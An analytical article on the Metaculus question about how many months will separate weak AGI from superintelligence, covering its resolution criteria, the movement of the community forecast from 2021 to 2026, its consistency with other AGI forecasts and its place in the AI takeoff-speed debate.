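# The Metaculus forecast of the time from weak AGI to superintelligence

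## What the question asks and what would settle it

Since the end of 2021, the forecasting website Metaculus has asked its users how many months will pass between the first "weak" artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the first superintelligent AI. A weak AGI is a single system with a modest but varied set of human abilities, while a superintelligent AI would equal or beat the best people at anything people can do. In mid-2026 the median forecast was 28.1 months. The middle half of the forecast ran from 8.45 months at the 25th percentile to 117 months, or nearly ten years, at the 75th.

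Volunteers on Metaculus, who need no qualifications, put probabilities on future events, and the site later scores them against what happened. The headline figure on each question is the community prediction, which the blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes as a "wisdom of crowds" aggregate of everyone forecasting on the site. Recent forecasts count for more than old ones. As a rule of thumb, a question with n forecasters needs about √n new predictions before the figure moves much. This question had 357 forecasters in mid-2026, so about 19 people could shift it noticeably.

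The interval matters in debates about AI "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff is short or abrupt and leaves developers and governments little time to notice and correct problems, while a slow one may give them years or decades. There is no agreed boundary between the two. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, the market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* requires both superintelligence and serious social, political or environmental disruption within six months of AGI.

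Metaculus user casens (2021) wrote question 9062, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. It opened on 30 December 2021, takes forecasts until 2150 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2200. Answers range from 0.033 months (one day) to 600 months (fifty years), and forecasters may also put probability below or above that range. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 1.2% probability of a gap shorter than a day and a 12.1% probability of one longer than fifty years.

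### The start of the clock

Metaculus defines weak AGI in an older question, number 3479, which the site lists as related to number 9062. That question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system to pass four tests, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person.

One criterion is that the system can reliably pass a Turing test "of the type" that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize. In this annual competition, which Hugh Loebner launched in 1990, a judge held typed conversations with a program and a person at the same time and then had to decide which was which. The silver medal was for a program that could pass in text alone, and no program ever won it. The competition has since lapsed, so a medal can no longer settle the matter. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021)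 resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025. The words "of the type" allow an equivalent test, but someone has to judge what is equivalent.

Another test uses Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing a pronoun that readers can't interpret from grammar alone. In "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a reader knows that "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The system must reach a human-level score on a robust version of the test, meaning one without the verbal clues that let a program guess.

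For mathematics, the system has to score at the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT (the American college admission exam) from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that was a score of 600. The system may see only images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams. It may also train on other mathematics problems if they are arguably distinct from the SAT.

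In the remaining test, the system must learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game, and explore all 24 rooms of its first level with less than 100 hours of real-time play. The player moves through a pyramid of rooms, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding traps that kill on contact. Some rooms are dark without a torch. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets very little feedback.

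A single "unified" system must meet all four requirements, and it must be able to talk about what it is doing, for instance by saying how it reached an answer in the mathematics exam or how far it has got in the game. Separate specialist programs behind a common front end would not count.

### The end of the clock

The standard for superintelligence is far higher than the one for weak AGI. Under question 9062, an AI is superintelligent if it can perform any task that humans could perform in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that field. Examples include competing in the top ranks of professional e-sports and physical sports, preparing and serving food, and giving psychotherapeutic support. They also include making original art, designing software and AI systems at a professional level, and finding scientific results that could have won a Nobel prize in 2021.

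The AI may design sub-agents to do these tasks, so one robot can beat professional footballers while a different sub-agent performs brain surgery. The AI qualifies if, for any given task, it already has the capacity or can learn or invent it in less than seven days, with access to the internet, computing power and resources similar to those of other AIs of its time.

The seven-day rule removes the need to check an endless list of tasks one at a time, which nobody could do. It also makes the finishing date depend on the physical world. A system that designs perfect robots but has to wait a year for a factory to build them would seem to fail, because it could not field a robot football team within a week. Whether "resources similar to contemporaneous AIs" includes a stock of robot bodies is open to interpretation, and that interpretation could move the finishing date by years.

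Vasco Grilo, who proposed a bet based on the question, argues that the definition points very much towards full automation because it includes cooking and sport. That seems logically right, since an AI that can match the best human at every task can technically do every job, although the definition leaves out whether doing so would be cheap or legal. A commenter on Grilo's proposal objected that the question is settled by "widespread media and historical consensus", which requires no automation. The two readings could give very different dates. Journalists might call a system superintelligent after it had won a Nobel prize, even if it still could not cook a decent meal and so did not meet the strict definition.

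For example, if on 1 March 2028 a developer announces a system that passes all four starting tests, and on 1 July 2030 another AI, from any developer, meets the definition of superintelligence, the question resolves at 28 months. That is almost exactly the mid-2026 median.

### Whether the starting tests measure general ability

Critics of question 3479 say that its tests are indicators, none of which implies generality. Apart from the Turing test, they are narrow tasks, and success at them is little evidence that a system could do anything else, including AI research. A laboratory could even train a system on these tasks just for publicity.

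Defenders cite the unity requirement. They argue that a single system that can converse, resolve pronouns, do school mathematics, learn a difficult game and talk about what it is doing would have to be general enough to do much else. Critics reply that one can train a single neural network on each task in turn, so that the same weights (the numbers that encode what a network has learned) handle all of them. Such a network is not a patchwork of sub-systems, but it might still be poor at everything outside its training.

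The critics have the stronger argument about the wording, because the unity clause excludes a patchwork of programs but not a single network trained specifically for the tests. This matters less for the first three tests, since the language models that people credit with passing them are general-purpose products that nobody built to satisfy Metaculus. The Atari game is the only test that requires the system to learn something within a limited amount of experience, and some forecasters think that passing the other tests alone would be far from AGI. But the rules do not forbid training on very similar games before the 100 hours begin.

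There is also no better test that everyone accepts, and Question 3479 at least gives people definite criteria to disagree about. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test.

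### Which tests AI systems had passed by late 2026

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about AI, counted three of the four as met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with a weak Turing test, leaving only the Atari game. These are three different models, so the list does not satisfy the unity condition. A single newer model could probably pass both the Winograd schemas and the mathematics, since newer models are stronger at both. The limit of ten SAT exams is harder to meet. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of internet text, which very likely includes more than ten old exams, and a strict reader could refuse the pass for this reason alone.

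It is harder to say whether AI has passed the Turing test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and local culture to expose the machine. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. This is about what guessing would produce, and the model met the criterion the researchers had set in advance. But the sample is so small that the result is also compatible with judges who are right, say, 60% of the time.

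*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that recent passes show only that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the test, one at which humans do badly. In one experiment, the participants had no clear instructions, and some of the humans imitated an AI for fun. The pass mark also varies. By one common convention, a machine passes if no more than about two thirds of judges identify it, while a newer proposal requires that judges do no better than chance at identifying it. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that people still disagree about whether language models have passed, and that those who think they have disagree about whether passing is a sign of intelligence.

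*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this would be the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, with a judge actively looking for weaknesses. This is still a good argument, since a judge can unmask even a very clever commercial chatbot by asking for something its makers trained it to refuse. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed by December 2024 with the community at 60%, and was still unresolved then. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) asks about a tougher version, and its median forecast in October 2025 was May 2029. That is well after the date forecasters were giving for weak AGI, which suggests that they expect an easier Turing test to be enough, although different people answered the two questions.

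Most commentators now see the game *Montezuma's Revenge* as the real obstacle to resolving the weak AGI question. The essay *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* considers the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and says it remains open because of the game. On the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of the game and the requirement for a unified system.

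Specialist programs can explore the whole level. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares its own method with an older one, Go-Explore. Neither program can hold a conversation or take an exam, but the new method reached the last of the 24 rooms in 60% of runs and Go-Explore did in 62%. The successful runs took a median of 43 million and 42 million frames, respectively. An Atari console shows about 60 frames a second, so the 100-hour allowance comes to 21.6 million frames, about half of what a typical successful run used.

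A report that an AI has "beaten" the first level may also not be enough to settle question 3479, which requires the AI to visit all 24 rooms. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) notes that a player can finish the level by collecting three of the four keys and visiting only 15 rooms.

General-purpose models may be closer than this record implies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in a benchmark of unfamiliar games without written instructions. Astra also kept compact notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own notation. *Montezuma's Revenge* requires roughly these skills, plus split-second timing. But the result doesn't show that Astra would pass that game, and developers have little reason to return to a forty-year-old title. The evidence on the Turing test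 is also indirect. For Astra, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and it warned against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several.

Metaculus could therefore date weak AGI well after systems of that ability exist. In mid-2026 the community still forecast it for September 2027. A later start date shortens the interval that question 9062 measures. In the invented example above, if nobody had run the Atari test until 1 March 2029, the answer would have been 16 months instead of 28, even though the technology improved just as fast.

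## How the community forecast has moved since 2021

Between November 2024 and mid-2026 the median forecast fell by a third, from 42.2 months to 28.1. Most of the drop had happened by July 2025. The median then rose and fell again, for a net change of less than two months.

The earliest figure is 41 months, which the blogger Scott Alexander cited from Metaculus in a 2022 essay on underpopulation. *Superintelligence*, an index to his blog, reproduces the line. The later figures come directly from Metaculus, mostly from the page for casens's question. The figure for 30 October 2025 appeared in the list of similar questions beside Anthony's question on weak AGI.

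| Date | Median (months) | Middle half (months) | Upper quartile divided by lower | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41 | – | – | – | *Superintelligence* |
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1 to 141.6 | 11.7 | 283 | casens |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.15 to 120 | 14.7 | 320 | casens |
| 28 October 2025 | 32.6 | – | – | 332 | casens |
| 30 October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.46 to 135 | 14.3 | 332 | Anthony |
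| Mid-2026 | 28.1 | 8.45 to 117 | 13.8 | 357 | Metaculus |

The forum discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* gives a much lower figure of about ten months, but that figure may come from an older Metaculus question about a superintelligent "oracle", an AI superhuman at answering questions.

The forecasts in the first two rows are similar, but they were recorded about two years apart, and the forecast may have moved in between. It fell by 12 months in the eight months after November 2024, and a change of that size could have happened and reversed during 2023.

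### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

On a question with a numeric answer, each forecaster submits a probability distribution. They draw it with sliders and can combine up to five weighted curves. Metaculus merges everyone's distributions into one and publishes the median and quartiles of the result. By default, the site leaves out forecasts from bots.

Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and ranks these from oldest to newest. The forecast with rank n gets a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718. If all 357 forecasts were still active in mid-2026, the newest one had about 2.8% of the total weight, ten times an equal share. The newest 25 together had about half the weight, while the older half of the forecasts had about 0.3%. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects the opinions of the last few dozen people to enter a forecast.

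Metaculus weights forecasts by the order in which they were made, not by their age, so a year-old forecast still counts for a lot if few people have forecast since. Between November 2024 and mid-2026 this question gained 74 forecasters, or about four a month. Existing forecasters also revise their answers, but the published totals don't show how often, so some of the most heavily weighted forecasts could be many months old.

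Metaculus' rule for withdrawing old forecasts barely affects this question. By default, the site withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. That is about five weeks for a question open for a year. This question is due to stay open for 128 years, so a forecast lasts nearly 13 years, and one made on the opening day could stand until late 2034. Forecasters can choose a different percentage, withdraw a forecast by hand, or "reaffirm" an earlier one. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* presented reaffirming as a remedy for forecasts that "grow stale".

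### Why the median can move when nobody changes their mind

Metaculus gives an example in which three forecasters put 80%, 60% and 20% on the same event, so the community prediction is 60%. If the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the prediction drops to 50%, although neither of the others has revised anything. Reaffirming a forecast can also move the prediction without anyone revising theirs. The reaffirmed forecast counts as a new one and moves to the top of the ranking, so someone whose forecast from 2022 had almost no weight could give it more weight than any other by pressing a button.

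Newcomers probably matter more. The number of forecasters rose by 37 between November 2024 and July 2025. If none of the earlier 283 had updated their forecasts, the 37 newcomers would have held about 68% of the weight in the community forecast. By interpolation between the published quartiles, the November 2024 forecasters gave about a 43% chance to a gap shorter than 29.9 months. The newcomers would have needed to give it only about 53% for the combined median to fall to 29.9 months. So 37 people who were slightly more inclined to expect a short gap could have produced the whole 12-month drop.

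Only the history of individual forecasts would show whether new forecasters moved the community prediction, older forecasters changed their minds, or both. New forecasters can also see the current community prediction before they choose their own numbers, which probably pulls them towards it. Metaculus hides the prediction when a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't influence the rest, but it seems to have hidden this one for only about a day.

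AI companies released many new models during those eight months, but the timing is weak evidence that one of them caused the drop, because the arrival of 37 people could explain the same numbers. The smaller movements are even harder to interpret. Between July and 30 October 2025 the median rose by about three months while 12 people joined, and by the same calculation those 12 could have held 30% of the weight. It also moved from 32.6 to 32.8 in two days when no new forecasters joined, presumably because an existing forecaster revised, renewed or withdrew a forecast.

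Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the community prediction as "robust". The weighting protects it against a single eccentric forecast, since even the newest forecast has less than 3% of the weight. But it offers little protection against a change in the kind of person who forecasts, especially on a question with so few forecasters.

### The spread and the tails

The forecasters did not move closer to agreement as the median fell. The upper quartile was 11.7 times the lower one in November 2024 and 13.8 times in mid-2026, because the lower quartile fell by 30%, nearly as much as the median, and the upper quartile by only 17%. The distance between the quartiles did shrink, from about 129 months to 109, but only because the whole range shifted towards shorter gaps. The ratio is the better measure here because answers run from one day to fifty years.

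A merged distribution can be wide because every forecaster is unsure whether the gap will be eight months or ten years, or because some are confident it will be short and others are confident it will be long. The published quartiles would look much the same in either case. The difference matters to anyone using the forecast. More evidence about AI research would help if forecasters are all unsure, but a split between them might come from disagreement about how to read the existing evidence.

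The figures for the extremes are more surprising:

| Date | Under one day | Over fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 10.7% |
| July 2025 | 1.2% | 12.1% |

While the median fell by 29%, the probability of an almost instant transition nearly halved and the probability of a gap of more than half a century rose slightly. If the whole community had come to expect faster progress, the first probability should have risen and the second fallen. In July 2025 the community considered a gap of over fifty years ten times as likely as one of under a day, up from five times in November 2024.

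However, these changes are so small that they are weak evidence of a shift in opinion. The newest of about 300 forecasts has roughly 3% of the total weight, so a single person who put nearly all their probability on a gap of less than a day could have supplied the entire 2.1%. As others made forecasts, that person's weight would have shrunk and the figure would have dropped without any change of opinion. The same goes for the long tail, which rose by only 1.4 percentage points.

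The levels are a little more informative than the changes. Forecasters build their distributions from logistic curves, which have fairly thick tails, so some probability ends up at the extremes even if no one deliberately put it there. A single logistic curve that roughly matches the November 2024 quartiles on a logarithmic scale would put about 8% above fifty years and 0.2% below one day. The forecast's probability above fifty years was not much higher than the curve's, but its probability below one day was about ten times as high, which suggests that at least one forecaster deliberately put probability on a transition within a day.

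### What forecasters stand to gain

The incentive to forecast carefully is weak on this question because Metaculus may not score it for decades. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that all the site's scores derive from the logarithmic score. On a numeric question, this is the natural logarithm of the probability density a forecaster gave to the correct answer, so forecasters do best by concentrating their probability near the truth and very badly if they are confident of something else. An answer outside the permitted range has no density, so Metaculus scores it like a yes-or-no question. If the gap turned out to be sixty years, the score would depend only on how much probability a forecaster had put above fifty.

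The logarithmic score is "proper", which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. With a fair die, for example, someone who gives the true 17% chance of rolling a six will average −0.45. Someone who says 5% will average −0.54, and someone who says 30% will average −0.50.

Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole scheduled life of the question, and if the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. Without this rule, forecasters could exploit questions that can only resolve early in one direction. For example, the question of whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030 can only resolve early as yes, so forecasters could say "almost certainly" at first and lower their forecast near the deadline.

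The question is scheduled to last 128 years, so if it resolves within a few years, the zeros will bring scores close to zero. If superintelligence arrived in July 2030 and settled the question, a person who started forecasting in July 2026 would have earned a score for four years, or about 3% of the question's scheduled length. The site's Baseline score compares a forecast with one that treats every answer as equally likely, and its maximum on a numeric question is 183. Someone who held that score for all four years would finish with fewer than 6 points. The median Baseline score on numeric questions is 14, which would shrink to less than half a point, and the worst possible forecast would lose only about 7 points. Metaculus' other main score, which compares forecasters with each other, shrinks in the same way.

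People who expect a long gap would have to wait much longer to find out how they did. There is also a real chance that nobody will get a score, because the definition of superintelligence is so open to interpretation that Metaculus might annul the question or resolve it as ambiguous, and it doesn't score questions in either case.

Forecasters have no reason to misreport their beliefs, but they also have little to gain from spending an afternoon on research. Their forecasts may still be careful, since many people presumably answer a question like this because the subject interests them rather than to earn points.

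Metaculus also has a respectable record on questions that have resolved. It reports that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. The Brier score is the average squared error of probability forecasts, where zero is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Another method, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records, scored 0.107. Treating novices and experts alike therefore made the forecast only slightly less accurate that year, and Metaculus has since retired the other method.

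But this record comes from questions that have already resolved. Metaculus attributes much of forecasters' improvement to regular practice and steady feedback, and forecasters have received no feedback on question 9062 since it opened.

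## Whether it fits Metaculus's other AGI forecasts

People have long accused Metaculus forecasters of contradicting themselves about AGI. In October 2025, adding the median gap forecast to the median date for weak AGI put superintelligence about three years before "general AI", a lesser milestone. In the second half of 2026, the same calculation put it ten months before. But adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, and a better calculation can remove the 2026 contradiction. A less noticed conflict, with a forecast for a superintelligent "oracle", is harder to resolve.

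Anthony's question on weak AGI supplies the starting date, and its median forecast has moved a great deal. The news site The Decoder reported that the median was 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and then, about a year later, January 2026. The question was still open after January 2026 had passed. The median was May 2027 in Metaculus' figures for July 2025 and June 2028 on 20 June 2026, before it returned to September 2027 later that year.

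Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), or question 5121, sets harder tests. The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* lists them:

- The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to unmask it.
- Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a one-eighth scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car.
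- On a large set of questions from many fields, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled, it must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
- It must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, and only its first answer to each problem counts.

Matthew Barnett wrote the oracle question, number 4123, which opened in May 2020, before casens's. It also counts months from the first weak AGI, but stops at an AI that is superhuman at answering questions.

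### The oracle and full superintelligence

An AI that can do anything people can do can also answer questions, so the oracle should come no later than full superintelligence. (Strictly, casens requires an AI only to match the best humans, while an oracle has to beat them, but the difference is probably small in practice.) The medians are in the right order:

| Date | Months to oracle | Months to superintelligent AI |
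|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20.8 | 48 |
| November 2024 | 19.7 | 42.2 |
| 28 October 2025 | 22.4 | 32.6 |

The upper quartiles are inconsistent. In late October 2025, the upper quartile was 159 months for the oracle and 135 months for superintelligence. The community therefore gave a 75% chance of superintelligence within 135 months of weak AGI and a lower chance of an oracle in the same time. No one person could consistently believe both. A year earlier, the quartiles were in the right order, at 119 months for the oracle and 142 months for superintelligence.

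The most likely cause is that the two questions have different forecasters. Barnett's question gained only nine forecasters between November 2024 and October 2025, for a total of 240, while casens's gained 49. The oracle forecast therefore probably contains more old predictions. That would also explain why the medians moved in opposite directions over the year, even though news about progress after weak AGI should usually move both the same way.

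### The charge of inconsistency

The better-known complaint is that the forecast seems to conflict with Metaculus's forecast for general AI. In the forum discussion where the ten-month figure appeared, one user noted that Metaculus put general AI in 2038, 11 years after weak AGI, and could not see how this fitted with superintelligence "~10 months after the first AGI". Another user agreed that the two were inconsistent and said people had already pointed this out at least twice.

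The exchange probably took place in the winter of 2022–23. By late March 2023, when the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* appeared, the forecast date for general AI had already fallen to about 2033.

The complaint is sound if the ten months refer to superintelligence as casens defines it. An AI that equals the best humans at every task can assemble a model car and pass a programming interview, so it would also be a general AI. But the ten months may well have come from Barnett's question, since the figure on casens's was 41 months in 2022. Barnett's question is about an oracle, which doesn't need to handle objects. A superhuman oracle could therefore arrive in 2028 and a robot that can build a model Ferrari only in 2038 without contradiction, though this would be odd, because the oracle could presumably give excellent advice on robotics.

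*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* uses the right question for the comparison, which is casens's. It subtracts the date for weak AGI, 14 April 2026, from the date for general AI, 26 January 2031, and gets 57 months. The median on casens's question was then 25.82 months. These forecast dates suggest that the post is from 2023 or 2024. If so, the gap forecast fell well below 40 months between the readings of 41 and 42.2.

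The author assumed that both intervals end at the same kind of AI and so should be equal. In fact superintelligence is the stricter standard, so the gap on casens's question should be the longer of the two. It has been shorter every time:

| Date | Weak AGI | General AI | Months between them | Months from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or 2024 | April 2026 | January 2031 | 57 | 25.8 |
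| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 32.8 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 | 28.1 |

The discrepancy shrank in 2026 mainly because the forecast date for general AI moved earlier. In February 2025 the forecast date was April 2030. It was June 2033 in October 2025 and February 2033 in June 2026, then moved to November 2030, and was back to April 2030 by early December 2026. The comparison can therefore change a lot even if the gap forecast stays the same.

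### Why the medians do not add up

One commenter on the post pointed out that the median of a difference need not equal the difference of the medians, even if every forecaster is consistent. The same is true of sums. Suppose two independent delays each have a 60% chance of lasting one month and a 40% chance of lasting 100 months. Each has a median of one month, so adding the medians gives two months. But the total has a 36% chance of being two months (0.6 × 0.6), a 48% chance of being 101 months and a 16% chance of being 200 months, so its median is 101 months.

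The Metaculus forecasts are lopsided in the same direction. In the second half of 2026, the upper quartile of the gap was 89 months above the median, while the lower quartile was 20 months below it. The forecast for weak AGI also had a long tail of late dates.

It is possible to work out a limit on how early the combined median can be. Let S be the number of months until weak AGI and G the number of months from then to superintelligence. Superintelligence can arrive within x months only if S and G are both at most x. If S and G are independent, it follows that

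P(S + G ≤ x) ≤ P(S ≤ x) × P(G ≤ x).

The median of the sum can't be earlier than the date at which the product on the right reaches 50%.

Metaculus publishes quartiles rather than the whole curve, so the calculation needs an assumption about shape. A simple choice is a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale, under which the odds of a wait shorter than x are (x/m)^k, where m is the median. The value of k has to make the odds three to one at the upper quartile. Counting from late July 2026, weak AGI has a median of 13.2 months and an upper quartile of 39.2, so k is about 1.01. For the gap, with 28.1 and 117 months, k is about 0.77. This gives the following chances, with the products worked out before rounding:

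| Date | Months from late July 2026 | Weak AGI has arrived | Gap is no longer than this | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early January 2030 (sum of the medians) | 41.3 | 76% | 57% | 44% |
| 8 November 2030 (median for general AI) | 51.4 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Mid-January 2031 | 53.5 | 80% | 62% | 50% |

On these assumptions, the median date for superintelligence is no earlier than January 2031, two months after the median for general AI. If the count starts in late October 2026, the earliest possible median is about March 2031.

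The true median would be later still, because the limit also counts cases in which superintelligence is more than eight years away, such as when weak AGI takes 50 months and the gap is another 50. Fitting the lower halves of the curves in the same way and combining the two distributions in full gives a median around the beginning of 2032, more than a year after the forecast for general AI. So adding 28.1 months to September 2027, which gives January 2030, is not a sound way to work out when Metaculus expects superintelligence.

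The October 2025 forecasts fit less well. The same method gives a limit of late 2031, which is too early to rule out a clash with June 2033. The full combination gives a median around mid-2033, about the same as for general AI. That is much better than a three-year contradiction but still awkward, because an AI that can outplay professional footballers should arrive later than one that can build a model car.

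### How much depends on independence

The start date and the gap may well be linked. Someone who thinks AI progress is fast will probably expect both an early weak AGI and a short gap, and an obstacle such as a shortage of computer chips could delay the start and lengthen the gap. If the link were perfect, so that a later start always meant a longer gap, the medians would add exactly. The median date for superintelligence would then be January 2030, and the ten-month discrepancy would return.

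There is also reason to expect the opposite link, because a delay in running the Atari test would push weak AGI back but shorten the gap. That link would tend to make it less likely that S and G are both short, so the January 2031 limit would still hold.

The first effect is probably stronger, since people disagree much more about the speed of AI progress than about when someone will run a test. That would put the median for superintelligence between January 2030 and early 2032. The median for general AI falls inside this range, so the published figures aren't enough to tell whether the 2026 forecasts conflict. Metaculus could find out by asking forecasters how long the gap would be if weak AGI came early and, separately, if it came late.

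### What inconsistency remains

The forecasts could conflict without any individual forecaster being inconsistent. In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast the arrival of general AI, but only 357 had forecast the gap. Some forecasters may not know about the other questions, and it is hard to keep every forecast up to date, as commenters on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* suggested.

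Another commenter suspected "unexploited arbitrage opportunities", meaning chances to profit from the mismatch. On a betting market, traders could buy the underpriced outcome and sell the overpriced one until the prices were consistent. Metaculus doesn't offer such trades, so a forecaster who spots a mismatch can only enter a better forecast on each question, for very little reward.

The general AI question also requires somebody to test the system and announce the result. A company with a superintelligent AI might not bother to have it assemble a model Ferrari kit, so the official date for general AI could fall after the one for superintelligence without any error by the forecasters. This could easily explain a few months, but hardly the three years that simple addition gave in October 2025, especially as Metaculus accepts a sufficiently similar demonstration.

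How forecasters read the definitions may matter more. Many may picture superintelligence as a brilliant mind on a computer and give little thought to the cooking and professional sport in casens's definition. The model car task in the general AI question makes the need for robotics much harder to miss. If so, the 28.1-month forecast is partly a forecast of superhuman thinking, and the gap should be longer under the definition as written.

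## How the forecast has been used and disputed in the takeoff debate

Few writers have cited the forecast, and those who did mostly wanted a quick estimate of how soon superintelligence would follow AGI. It does little to resolve the argument over fast and slow takeoff, because the median counts as a moderate takeoff under one common definition, and the length of the gap hardly matters under another.

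### Who has cited it

Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten used the 41-month figure in "Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries" (2022). In the passage that *Superintelligence* reproduces, he added the 41 months to Metaculus's AGI date, which he took as 2029, and gave this as the reason he couldn't bring himself to join a contest to predict the world of 2050. He put only even odds on such a drastic change by then, but he would still have felt silly guessing which issues would dominate American politics.

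His argument depends almost entirely on the date for AGI and very little on the gap forecast. If AGI arrives in 2029, the gap would have to last more than 20 years for superintelligence to arrive after 2050, and the forecast's upper quartiles on record are all under 12 years.

Alexander's "The Extinction Tournament" (2023) discussed a contest in which experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-term questions) estimated the risk of human extinction. The organisers had not asked when superintelligence would arrive. Alexander wrote that Metaculus expected it "very shortly after" human-level intelligence, but that he didn't know whether the superforecasters agreed. His phrase fits the question about a superintelligent oracle at least as well as it fits casens's question, for which the only reading from around that time was 25.8 months. Both questions start from weak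 AGI, which is a lower bar than human-level intelligence.

In January 2025, Vasco Grilo offered to bet $10,000 against people who expected advanced AI much sooner than the median expert, with the Metaculus question deciding the winner (Grilo, 2025, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*). If the question resolves unambiguously by the end of 2028, Grilo pays. If it is still unresolved, the other person pays in January 2029. The amount is adjusted for US consumer price inflation. The number of months the question resolves to doesn't affect who wins, so someone who expects a very short gap should still refuse the bet if they don't expect weak AGI until 2035.

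At even odds, the bet is neutral for someone who sees a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028. Combining Metaculus's 2026 forecasts for weak AGI and the gap, with the same curves as before, gives about a 29% chance if the two are independent and about 43% if they are perfectly linked, so anyone who agrees with Metaculus should turn the bet down.

One commenter objected that many people with short timelines also expect superintelligence to be a disaster, so they wouldn't expect to be alive to collect if they won. Grilo answered that a later deadline could compensate for this. Someone who is 60% confident of winning, and thinks there is an 80% chance of getting paid if they win, would still expect a profit of 8% of the stake (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4). But he conceded that no deadline would work for someone pessimistic enough.

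In January 2026 another commenter warned that the vague definition of weak AGI might prevent the question from resolving cleanly. Grilo replied that nobody would pay if the question resolved as ambiguous. That is fair to both sides, but a delayed resolution could be unfair. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 and Metaculus had still not settled the date of weak AGI by January 2029, the person who had been right would have to pay.

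Grilo had also approached some prominent people about similar bets, without success, and thought the most likely explanation was that people don't really believe in short timelines. That lack of success is weak evidence for this explanation, because the commenters gave good reasons why someone who does believe in short timelines might refuse to bet.

### Which side the median supports

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book on superintelligence shaped much of this debate, sorted takeoffs by length. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The median forecast of 28.1 months is moderate, as is the whole middle half of the forecast. At the extremes, forecasters consider a slow takeoff of over fifty years much more likely than a fast one of under a day.

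However, Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI, which could come well after weak AGI. Suppose weak AGI arrives in September 2027, AI stays below human level until January 2030, and it then becomes superintelligent within a week. Casens's question would resolve at about 28 months, but Bostrom would call this a fast takeoff.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, prefers to define takeoff speed by economic growth. He expects a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says world output now doubles about every 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than current growth.

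Christiano's main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since at least 2008 that AI will improve very abruptly. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so progress should speed up gradually. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month or even an hour, because feedback loops can have sharp thresholds. His example was a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more on average but grows without limit if each produces 1.001. Alexander was not convinced by the comparison, because he thought any AI able to improve itself consistently was already past the threshold. He also thought that people who predict a sudden jump after a long period of gradual progress need positive evidence for it.

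Metaculus has a separate question on Christiano's test. In April 2022 its forecasters gave a slow takeoff a 69% chance, down about 4% after the debate. Rafael Harth asked readers to place themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), and the median moved from 5 to 7. That looks like a bigger shift, although the forecasters and the readers were probably quite different groups.

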